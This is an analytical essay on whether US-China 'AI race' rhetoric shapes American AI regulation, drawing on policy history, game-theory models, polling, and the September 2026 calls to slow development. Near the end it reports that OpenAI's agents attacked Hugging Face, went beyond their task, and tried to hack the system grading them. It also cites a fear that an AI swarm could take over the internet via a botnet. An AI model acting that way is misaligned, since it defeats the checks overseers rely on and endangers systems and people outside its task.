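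The White House called off the ceremony on 21 May, about three hours before it was due to start. Trump told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had called the president that morning. He reportedly told him some companies feared that voluntary review would become licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead. Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Zuckerberg also helped persuade the White House to delay the order, while OpenAI supported it. Musk publicly disputed that he had pressed for the delay, according to PYMNTS.

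This case ties the argument to a decision more closely than any other, because the president himself gave China as his reason for stopping a particular measure. It may not have been his main reason, though. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source as saying that Trump "just hates regulation." Fortune (2026) describes Sacks as believing that any federal regulation would harm innovation and American companies, regardless of competition with China.

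Trump signed a very similar order 12 days later. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the lobbying firm BGR, lists only two notable differences. The access period fell from 90 days to 30, and the Commerce Secretary gained a formal role in consultations. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks may have won the delay but "lost the war."

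At most, then, the China argument caused a 12-day delay and cut 60 days from a voluntary program. The White House's signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, places the remaining 30 days before a developer shares the model with "trusted partners" such as operators of critical infrastructure. Some summaries wrongly imply that the 30 days run up to the public launch, which may come later.

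### One rivalry, opposite policies

Almost everyone in these disputes agrees that the United States should stay ahead of China. They disagree about what that requires.

| Who | Proposed policy | How it would beat China |
|---|---|---|
| Biden officials, Anthropic's Dario Amodei | Restrict chip exports | Keeps China from building the most powerful AI first |
| Nvidia, David Sacks | Sell American chips more widely | Makes the world, China included, depend on American technology |
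| Palantir, Scale AI | Spend more on military AI | Gets AI into American weapons and planning sooner |
| OpenAI in 2025 | Build data centers faster, loosen copyright limits | Lets American labs train bigger models on more data |
| Autumn Dorsey, Heritage Foundation | Pass federal safety standards | Gives Americans a reason to trust AI and use it |
| Yusuf Mahmood, America First Policy Institute | Set security standards for AI labs | Makes American technology harder to steal |

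The two sides in the dispute over chips disagree about what winning means. Biden's advisers increasingly thought that AGI might arrive soon and give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. If so, every advanced chip that reaches China is dangerous. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser under Trump, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction." If Krishnan is right, market share matters more, and Nvidia's sales to Chinese companies at least take business from Huawei.

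Most of these people would also gain from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells chips, Palantir and Scale AI sell to the Pentagon, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that need those chips. That's a good reason to examine their arguments rather than their sincerity, though it doesn't make any of them wrong.

Dorsey makes a conservative case for regulation. Like Sacks, she accepts that the United States is in an AI race with China, but she sees the race as a reason to regulate. She argues that China can order people to adopt AI, while American companies have to persuade them. She cites surveys in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, saw AI products as more beneficial than harmful. In another survey, 81% of respondents said they would be more willing to trust AI if laws governed its use. Census data showed that only about 10% of American businesses had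 adopted AI when she wrote in December 2025. Dorsey would let Congress override state laws, but only after it had passed federal standards to replace them.

Her evidence is weaker on whether rules would raise adoption. People who tell a pollster that regulation would reassure them may not change what they do, and Chinese enthusiasm for AI could have many causes besides China's rules. But her argument exposes a gap in the case for deregulation, since a country can build the best models and still benefit less from them than a rival that uses worse models everywhere.

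### Would a safety rule cost America its lead?

Regulation would give China the lead only if it slowed American labs, China kept going at full speed, and the lost time mattered. People who invoke China often assert all three at once.

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated the cost to American labs of laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws mainly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic risks, protect whistleblowers and report dangerous results.

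Alexander estimated the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already do such tests, at $5 million and $15 million. Allowing for higher salaries, he assumed a big lab would spend $25 million. He expected OpenAI's next flagship model to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add no more than 0.1%. People who worked at AI labs told him that most of the burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1%. Later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%. With 2% added in total, American labs that could have trained a model ten times as big as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as big.

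Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. This allows a rough conversion of cost into time, if each doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months:

time lost = value of a tenfold advantage × log₁₀(1 + extra cost)

| Extra training cost | Time lost |
|---|---|
| 2%, Alexander's estimate | 3 to 6 days |
| 10%, if a rule costs far more than he thinks | 15 to 30 days |
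| 100%, if ten such rules accumulate | 110 to 220 days |

Losing a few days hardly matters when Chinese models trail by three to eight months, but losing 110 to 220 days could use up most or all of that lead. So the debate is partly about whether today's modest rules will become stricter.

The estimate depends heavily on the price of a training run. For a model that costs $1 billion to train, the same $25 million would be 2.5% of the training cost, excluding staff and delay. Such rules would burden smaller developers more, which is why SB 53 and the RAISE Act focus on the largest companies.

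A delay before release can hurt American labs more than the testing itself. If they had held every model for the 90 days in the first draft of Trump's order, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind at its release, would have reached the market 26 days before the matching American model. The American lab would still have had its model and could have spent those months training the next one. It would have lost customers rather than capability, though fewer customers would also have meant less money for chips. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, call a 90-day window "a real cost." They also ask whether the government has enough testers, since developers had recently released six models in three months.

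Alexander concedes that other kinds of AI regulation may do more damage. In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems. It requires schools, hospitals and employers that use AI in decisions to assess its impact every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. Such a law costs OpenAI little but may deter a small business from using AI at all, and he thinks China is most likely to win on adoption. Some safety rules may even help American labs stay ahead. For instance, SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights, an obvious target for Chinese spies.

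The claim that China would not slow down holds for only some limits. Sheehan points out that Chinese developers face far heavier testing before launch than American developers would have faced under either version of Trump's order. That is a good answer to Schmidt and Sacks, because SB 1047 and the June order also dealt with testing before release. But it doesn't address opposition to limits on training, since Chinese rules place few restrictions on in-house training.

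Most advocates of stopping frontier training don't want the United States to stop alone. The campaign group PauseAI, for example, calls for a treaty that China would also have to sign. Critics can still doubt that Beijing would sign or comply, but that is an objection to the treaty's prospects rather than to the effect of an American rule.

How much lost time would matter is the hardest question, and nobody can settle it from current evidence. If the first country to build AGI could dominate all the others, losing even a month might be decisive. If AI spreads more like electricity, a month's delay in releasing one model will matter much less than how widely factories and armies use AI.

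Anyone who thinks small delays are decisive should worry much more about China's access to chips. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, for the computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to 10, and if Washington approved the sale of advanced chips to China, it would fall to about 2. A change from 10 to 9.8 is trivial by comparison. Alexander especially criticizes Sacks for fighting safety rules in the name of beating China while working to loosen chip controls. Sacks replies that Chinese AI running on American chips is better than China learning to make its own.

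### The case for worrying about China

The best reason to take the concern seriously is that the American lead is smaller than Alexander assumed, which leaves less room for mistakes. When he wrote, a lead of one or two years looked plausible, but most measures from 2026 put it well under a year.

In the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), Michael Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute adds that China has been closing the gap partly by taking American technology. He cites Chinese distillation of American models and a $2.5 billion chip-smuggling case that the Justice Department announced in March 2026. Mahmood told a House committee that stolen technology also supports China's military, and that Iran had recently attacked American forces with weapons that used Chinese AI.

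Some of Rosen's evidence is weaker than it looks. To show that Beijing outspends Washington on AI, he cites research budgets of $1.03 trillion in China and $1.01 trillion in the United States, but these cover every field of research. He also reports that American companies were spending more than $700 billion on AI data centers over two years.

Rules can also burden American developers but not Chinese ones. China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) reported that the voluntary testing program under Trump's order would not cover Chinese open-weight models. An American business could then download an untested Chinese model while an American lab was still waiting for the government to finish testing its model. Voluntary programs also sometimes become mandatory, as Frazier and Rozenshtein accept.

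These are reasons to prefer well-designed rules that are inexpensive to follow and to monitor their combined effect, but they are poor reasons to have no rules. The witnesses Rosen quotes don't ask for that. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, wants strict enforcement of chip controls. Mahmood wants security standards for frontier labs and more money for the government's testers at CAISI.

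### Is Beijing behind American opposition to AI?

In 2026 some supporters of the AI industry went further and claimed that China was helping to organize American opposition to the industry. Most of the dispute was about data centers, which use a lot of electricity and face resistance from towns across the country.

Chinese state media have criticized American data centers. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* found an October 2025 video from the broadcaster CGTN that blamed "energy-hungry data centers" for rising prices. China Daily ran an article on soaring American electricity bills in March 2026, and in April Global Times complained about energy use. China subsidizes up to half the energy costs of some of its own data centers. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, argued in the Washington Examiner column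 *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (2026) that a moratorium would pause only American AI.

The articles are evidence of what Beijing would like Americans to think, but they don't show that many Americans read them or that any readers changed their minds.

There was also a covert effort. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run by a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. The operators posed as Americans and produced comments and cartoons about data centers driving up power bills. Fake accounts posted these on X with links to real news stories. OpenAI needs data centers and so had reason to exaggerate the threat, but it reported that most posts drew little or no response. In August, X announced that it had found 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. *China is secretly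 fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reports that about 200 of them had posted on AI and energy in ways that could manipulate the debate.

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in May that some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money." Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who was backing a huge data center in Utah, said on Fox that month that his team had found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese government. He named a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, and a consulting firm, Elevate Strategies. Both denied it. NPR checked the nonprofit's tax records and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade, according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*.

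On 26 June the Fox Business anchor Maria Bartiromo read a correction on air, saying that O'Leary had "no evidence" that the groups or people he named received Chinese money and that Fox knew of none either (Media Matters, 2026). The network apologized for the error, according to Status. China Daily has since cited the apology as proof that Americans accuse China without evidence.

Independent researchers have found little to support the larger theory. "We haven't found much," Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR. Linvill couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers but saw no need for them, because the people objecting to data centers were real. Masley (2026) reviewed the published reports in August in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*. He accepts that a billionaire aligned with the Communist Party funds networks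 of fringe American groups, and that these groups have helped block data centers in one or two places with the support of many angry residents, but he considers the overall effect negligible.

The size of the domestic opposition makes that judgment plausible. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, across 49 states. In a Gallup poll in May, 71% of Americans opposed a data center in their community, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). A few hundred barely read accounts can't explain opposition this widespread. Congressional Republicans nonetheless asked the FBI and White House advisers in June to brief them on foreign campaigns against data centers.

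Critics made a similar accusation against Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a national moratorium on new data centers. On 29 April 2026, he held a discussion at the Capitol on the existential threat of AI with two scientists from North American universities and two Chinese experts, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI." A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and Rosen compared it to asking foxes about henhouses.

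In the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, neither Chinese guest mentioned data centers or asked the United States to slow down alone. Zeng said nobody knows how to keep superintelligence safe and the world should stop pursuing it for now. Xue called the idea of a race between the two countries inaccurate and proposed joint work on safety standards. He also said that Chinese regulators avoid heavy punishment except when the public is in clear danger, and that their system still has weaknesses.

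Both men work for institutions that answer to the Chinese state, and Beijing would welcome it if Americans stopped thinking of AI as a race. That is a reason to check their claims against other evidence, but it doesn't make their warning about superintelligence false, particularly when American scientists on the same panel gave it too. Sanders told reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could meet as well, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Within about a week, Transformer noted, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments might open official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

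In early September, Trump again brought up data centers, writing that China "could not be happier" when American towns turn them away (Fortune, 2026). He may well be right, but China can benefit from a town's decision without playing any part in it, and residents still have to weigh the jobs and tax revenue against their electricity bills.

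## Can believing in a race create one?

Americans who oppose AI rules because of China often predict that Beijing won't hold its labs back, whatever Washington does. If Washington speeds up because of that prediction, Chinese officials have more reason to speed up too. The prediction may then come true partly because people believed it.

This is a version of the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. A country that arms for its own protection makes its neighbors feel less safe, so they arm in turn, and everyone can end up in more danger even though nobody wanted a fight. Doing nothing is also risky, because the neighbor may be hostile. AI is prone to this problem because the same model can find software flaws for defenders or for attackers, and a government that learns of a rival's new model can't easily tell which use the rival intends.

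### Two versions of the same choice

Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to restrain their frontier labs or race, without knowing the other's decision. The table scores the outcomes for either country, and higher is better.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is best because it gives both countries time to make AI safe. If only one country races, it gains an advantage and the other falls behind, but both face more dangerous technology.

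If *p* is the chance that the rival restrains its labs, the average scores are:

restraint = 4*p*

racing = 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is better when 4*p* is more than 2 + *p*, where *p* is the chance that China will hold back. That means *p* must be above two thirds. If American officials put the chance at 80%, restraint scores 3.2 and racing 2.8. If a year of alarming speeches lowers their estimate to 50%, restraint scores 2 and racing 2.5, so they race, although nothing in China has changed. Chinese officials who expect this should race too, since racing would score 2 and restraint 0. Both countries then score 2 when they could have had 4, and each can cite the other's behavior as proof that it was right to race.

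Game theorists call this an assurance game because each side would hold back if it were sure enough that the other would too. Misplaced trust also does harm, since a country that holds back while its rival races scores 0 when it could have scored 2.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first country to build AGI could dominate the other. Racing then scores 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any *p*. Even a country that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round of it, beliefs about the rival make no difference. The two countries would have to change the scores to change the result. A treaty with inspections and penalties that took two points off racing alone would restore the assurance game.

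So people who argue about race rhetoric are partly arguing about how much a country would gain by racing alone. *Nuclear fallacy*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts the gain very high. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know AGI is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. Another Lowy article doubts that any lead would be decisive. It expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, and notes that the United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition and its risks are real but questions whether the winner would gain a permanent advantage.

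The answer depends partly on how dangerous a rushed AGI would be. Suppose it has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves everyone with 0. Racing alone is then worth 2.5 rather than 5, and mutual racing 1 rather than 2, so restraint is best whenever *p* is above 40%. Leaders who believed the warnings in *Nuclear fallacy* might therefore not be in a prisoner's dilemma, though leaders who thought the risk was 5% still would be.

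Restraint can also last in the prisoner's dilemma if the two countries choose repeatedly, can see what the other did, and would answer cheating by racing from then on. With these scores, each round needs at least a one in three chance of leading to another. But if the winner of one round could dominate for good, there would be no next round in which to punish cheating.

### Hostility, information and safety

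The best-known formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about how many safety precautions the racers take. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI works as intended, and otherwise there is a disaster.

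A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its hostility toward that team. If its hostility is 0, it doesn't care who wins, and if its hostility is 1, it considers the other team's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is:

1 − µ ÷ (hostility × number of teams)

or zero if that comes out negative. For two teams with a hostility of 1 and µ set to 1, the chance is 50%. The paper has longer formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ still at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

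| Teams and hostility | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater hostility makes the outcome worse in every row of the table. Race rhetoric moves Americans toward a hostility of 1 if it convinces them that a Chinese success would be as bad as a catastrophe. A higher µ makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than skimping on precautions.

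It is more surprising that information makes things worse. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety has a simple formula, up to a maximum of 1:

safety = lead ÷ hostility

With a lead of 0.2 and a hostility of 1, the winner's AI is 20% safe. Halving the hostility raises that to 40%.

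The same formula shows why information sometimes helps. Two fully hostile teams that know nothing about capabilities each choose a safety level of 50%. If they can see each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a level above 50% when it is more than 0.5 ahead, which happens in a quarter of cases. Publishing test results is therefore most dangerous when the results are close. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can damage the trust that agreements need.

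The model is too simple for its percentages to be forecasts for real AI. It assumes that there is one prize and one winner, that every team is equally hostile to every other, and that all of them know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds. According to the paper, a fuller version would include uncertain information and unequal hostility, and would let the race unfold over time. The model also assumes that the teams are already racing, so it supports the claim that hostility makes a race more dangerous, but it can't show that a mistaken belief starts one.

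### Warnings about race rhetoric

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict could become more likely. But they also thought the rhetoric reflected real changes, including China's ambitious national goals and companies' competition for a small pool of researchers.

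Ó hÉigeartaigh later went further in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which argues that the story of two countries racing toward a decisive strategic advantage is overstated and could become self-fulfilling. If Chinese leaders concluded that America was trying to gain permanent dominance over them, they might start the program that Americans already attribute to them. His *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

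The evidence on Beijing's aims mostly supports him, since official plans stress spreading AI through the economy. But Z.ai's planned self-training system and the September 2026 road map to self-improving AI make the story of a race less fictional than it was in 2025. Belief in a race may have prompted these plans, or Chinese labs may have made them anyway. Nobody can tell which from the timing alone.

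In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation achieves it, not whether "race" is the right word. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that countries must give up safety oversight to win, and says this idea falsely promises a durable lead, faster innovation and greater security.

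Abiri's most relevant argument here is that if rivals catch up within months, a country that drops its safety rules gives up lasting protection for a brief lead. As evidence, Abiri cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Those figures come from the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI index and have the same weakness as its 2.7% figure for 2026, but the estimates that measure the gap in months also suggest that American leads are short.

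A short lead makes racing alone worth less, which is a reason to think the countries are in an assurance game. But a short lead also gives a country with tough rules little time before a less careful rival overtakes it. Abiri replies that deregulation leaves everyone exposed to cyberattacks now, to bioweapons later and eventually to AI that nobody can control. That is a strong case for rules that both countries adopt, but a weaker one for rules that only one adopts, because an American lab's safeguards won't stop someone from misusing a Chinese model.

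On innovation, Abiri says companies report that well-designed governance streamlines their work. But much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, which may not be a good guide to the effects of regulating AI training. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness.

### The missile gap

The United States badly misjudged a race during the Cold War. In the late 1950s, key American experts were convinced they were in a desperate race with a totalitarian opponent, according to a passage from Daniel Ellsberg's memoir *The Doomsday Machine* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). Ellsberg worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. The Soviet Union had launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was boasting about mass-producing missiles. John F. Kennedy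 made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

In June 1961, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, after studying new satellite photographs, they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. Ellsberg later put the true number at four. The United States had about 40 at the time, so the gap was about ten to one in America's favor.

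*Are you really in a race?*, an essay that applies this history to AI, treats the American missile build-up of 1957 to 1962 as a sprint that well-meaning people supported because of a mistake. The false belief that the Soviet Union was ahead helped produce an American lead, and the Soviet Union then expanded its own arsenal. The United States eventually had 1,054 intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union had about 1,600 built or under construction when the two countries agreed to freeze their numbers in 1972.

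A false belief may have started the race, but it can't explain why the United States kept building long after its agencies had corrected their estimate. The Soviet Union also wanted a large missile force anyway, and its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave it another reason to build one.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article accepts that some sprints are justified, and recommends that countries gather as much intelligence on their rivals as possible and assess it soberly. Countries can easily test AI models that rivals have released, but they can't use satellite photographs to see what a lab is training.

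Many Americans think China leads in AI, though most measures from 2026 put Chinese models three to eight months behind. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36% of adults thought China was more advanced in developing AI, while 12% thought the United States was. Another 18% called the two about equal, and 33% weren't sure. The missile gap, by contrast, misled experts and officials, who had the power to act on it. Today's officials mostly know that American labs lead, and they worry about how long that will last.

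### How big a lead would be enough?

Zilan Qian of GovAI thinks no lead will ever feel big enough. In an essay for ChinaTalk, Qian describes a trip to Washington where several people said the United States needed tighter export controls to get far enough ahead to feel comfortable slowing down. Qian asked how far that was, and nobody had a clear answer.

One reason, Qian argues, is that people keep adding new measures to the comparison. When tests show China behind on frontier models, someone points out that it has more electricity, more engineers or more data. Others say it is better at selling AI products, its open-weight models are more widely used, or its economy will adopt AI faster. Qian calls these six beliefs the "but China" bundle and replies in detail to the three about resources.

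| Supposed Chinese advantage | Qian's reply |
|---|---|
| Talent is returning home | Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Leading Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much |
| China generates twice as much electricity | Industry uses almost two thirds of it, and power can't replace missing chips |
| Surveillance and a closed internet provide more data | Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and Chinese companies have little incentive to share what they hold |

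The reply about data also depends on a change in how labs train models. Raw text matters most in pre-training, when a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of it. Qian cites estimates that pre-training would fall from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while post-training, which uses specialized data and practice tasks, would rise from about 5% to 55%. China's industry for producing that kind of data is much less developed than America's.

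In Qian's view, people mistake China's ambitions for achievements, its resources for usable capabilities, and a few striking examples for the whole picture. American experts made the first kind of mistake about the Soviet Union when they believed Khrushchev's boasts. Americans make a similar mistake when they read a target in a Chinese plan as a description of what China can already do.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) offers some evidence that this anxiety isn't mainly about AI. In a survey of 2,000 Americans, 72% rated their concern about China leading the world in AI at 6 or more out of 10. People who knew more about AI were more eager for America to lead, but no more or less worried about China leading. RAND infers that the worry comes from wider views of competition with China.

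Qian's argument is stronger on resources than on adoption. Electricity and engineers matter to the frontier only if they produce better models, so counting them separately from the models counts the same thing twice. But if Chinese factories and armed forces made much better use of slightly weaker models, China could gain more from AI overall, and an American could reasonably worry about that. That worry is a reason to refuse a slowdown at the frontier only if the slowdown would also delay American adoption.

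One answer to Qian's question, based on the assurance game, is that a lead is big enough when slowing down alone is no worse than a race. A lead matters because it reduces the loss from holding back alone. If the leading country would score 1 rather than 0 after holding back alone, it would need only a 50% chance that its rival would also hold back. If it would score 2, it could hold back without being worse off, whatever its rival did. People who want a bigger lead first could at least say how many months of lead they think this requires.

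The way a country gets its lead may also cancel some of the benefit. In the Armstrong model, if chip controls increase an American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raise hostility from 0.5 to 0.75, the winner's safety stays at 40%.

### Does talk of a race change minds?

The experiments suggest that believing in a race makes people more willing to build weapons, while support for rules and cooperation seems less affected. The oldest is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American opinion. Everyone read that analysts thought an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random. One quoted a security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. One of these quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the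 good of all people.

The call to stay ahead of China barely changed people's views, perhaps because they had already read about the race. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The Hawking article gave much the same warning about war, so the difference may come from the speaker or the wording. People also didn't see investment and cooperation as opposites, as their answers on the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

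*AI on the Battlefield?* reports a more recent experiment, part of a survey of 2,500 Americans. Telling people that other countries, whether rivals or allies, were already developing autonomous weapons raised their support for American ones but did not change their support for global cooperation to limit AI in war. The effect of news about allies suggests that some people don't want their country to be left behind by anyone.

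Ordinary polls show the same shift on weapons. In a 2018 Brookings survey, 30% of internet users wanted AI developed for warfare, and 45% did if adversaries were already developing it. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which support for AI-enabled weapons rose from 39% to 53% if other countries developed them first.

Most polls find that people want AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall), 80% of adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The question about rules didn't mention China, but questions in other polls have. A Fox News poll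 described by Balara (2025) found that eight in ten voters favored careful development, while two in ten favored rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, but it gives no exact percentages.

One poll, by Public First (2025), found instead that Americans in both parties were torn over whether slowing AI would be worth it if China took the lead. The wording may explain the difference. Supporting "careful" development is easier than accepting a loss to China, and a poll that presents the loss as certain should find less support for rules than one that presents it as possible.

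These polls don't show how much mentioning China changes views on regulation, because they don't put the same question to similar people with and without the mention. A proper test would randomly split people into three groups and ask them all whether AI companies should have to pass safety tests before release. One group would see only the question, another would first read a sentence about China catching up, and the third would first read a sentence about China's own testing rules. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, came close when they showed almost 6,200 people an unattributed quote from David Sacks about cutting red tape to help American companies "win," but the quote didn't mention China. Only 35% agreed with it, and 21% disagreed.

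Focus groups can show how people reason, though they are too small to give percentages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if America regulated itself. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Like rational players in the assurance game, they were willing to hold back if they were confident that the other side would too.

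It may be better to look for the effect among presidents, legislators and lab executives than in public opinion, because they decide how fast AI develops. Trump's delay of the June executive order suggests that the race argument can influence at least one of them for a while.

### What would remain without the rhetoric

Even if everyone stopped saying "race," the United States and China would still be military rivals. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, so "arms race" is the wrong description. He still thinks military competition over AI is dangerous. If a country believes its rival is about to field a new system, it may cut short testing of its own, and a malfunction could then start or widen a conflict. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) made a similar argument.

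*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites earlier research suggesting that the riskiest period comes just after AI makes a new military capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. Intense competition gives countries a reason to deploy the technology before that period ends. This can happen even when two governments have assessed each other perfectly, so better information wouldn't prevent it.

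Chinese writers also object to talk of a race. A paper from Tsinghua CISS says that defining the relationship as a race will reinforce division and mistrust, and proposes managing shared risks separately from the competition over capabilities. The proposal is close to Sheehan's idea of AI safety in parallel.

American companies would also keep racing one another. This follows from Ó hÉigeartaigh's own view that they are pursuing superintelligence while China is not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, investors and researchers, and none of them could safely pause for a year even if every Chinese lab closed. If that is right, calmer language about China would slow American AI less than critics of the rhetoric hope.

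But a race among American companies is much easier to stop than one between countries. Congress can pass a law that binds every American lab and penalizes any that cheats, which would change the payoffs in the way needed to escape a prisoner's dilemma. No legislature can bind both the United States and China. Even if competition at home determines how fast the labs move, fear of China still matters because it is one of the main arguments against such a law.

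## What happened when American developers proposed slowing down in September 2026?

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American labs called for slower AI development. Chinese officials then faced the question of whether the Americans meant it, which American officials often ask about Beijing's statements on AI safety.

The calls had begun in June and July, when OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, several Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said publicly that safety might require deliberately slowing down. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that mainstream Chinese media gave these statements some coverage. The Chinese government didn't respond, and no major policy debate followed.

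### Amodei's essay

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was July's attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

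Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them to prevent those dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had. He proposed three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order. First, every frontier lab would give evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies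 would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, giving evaluators access.

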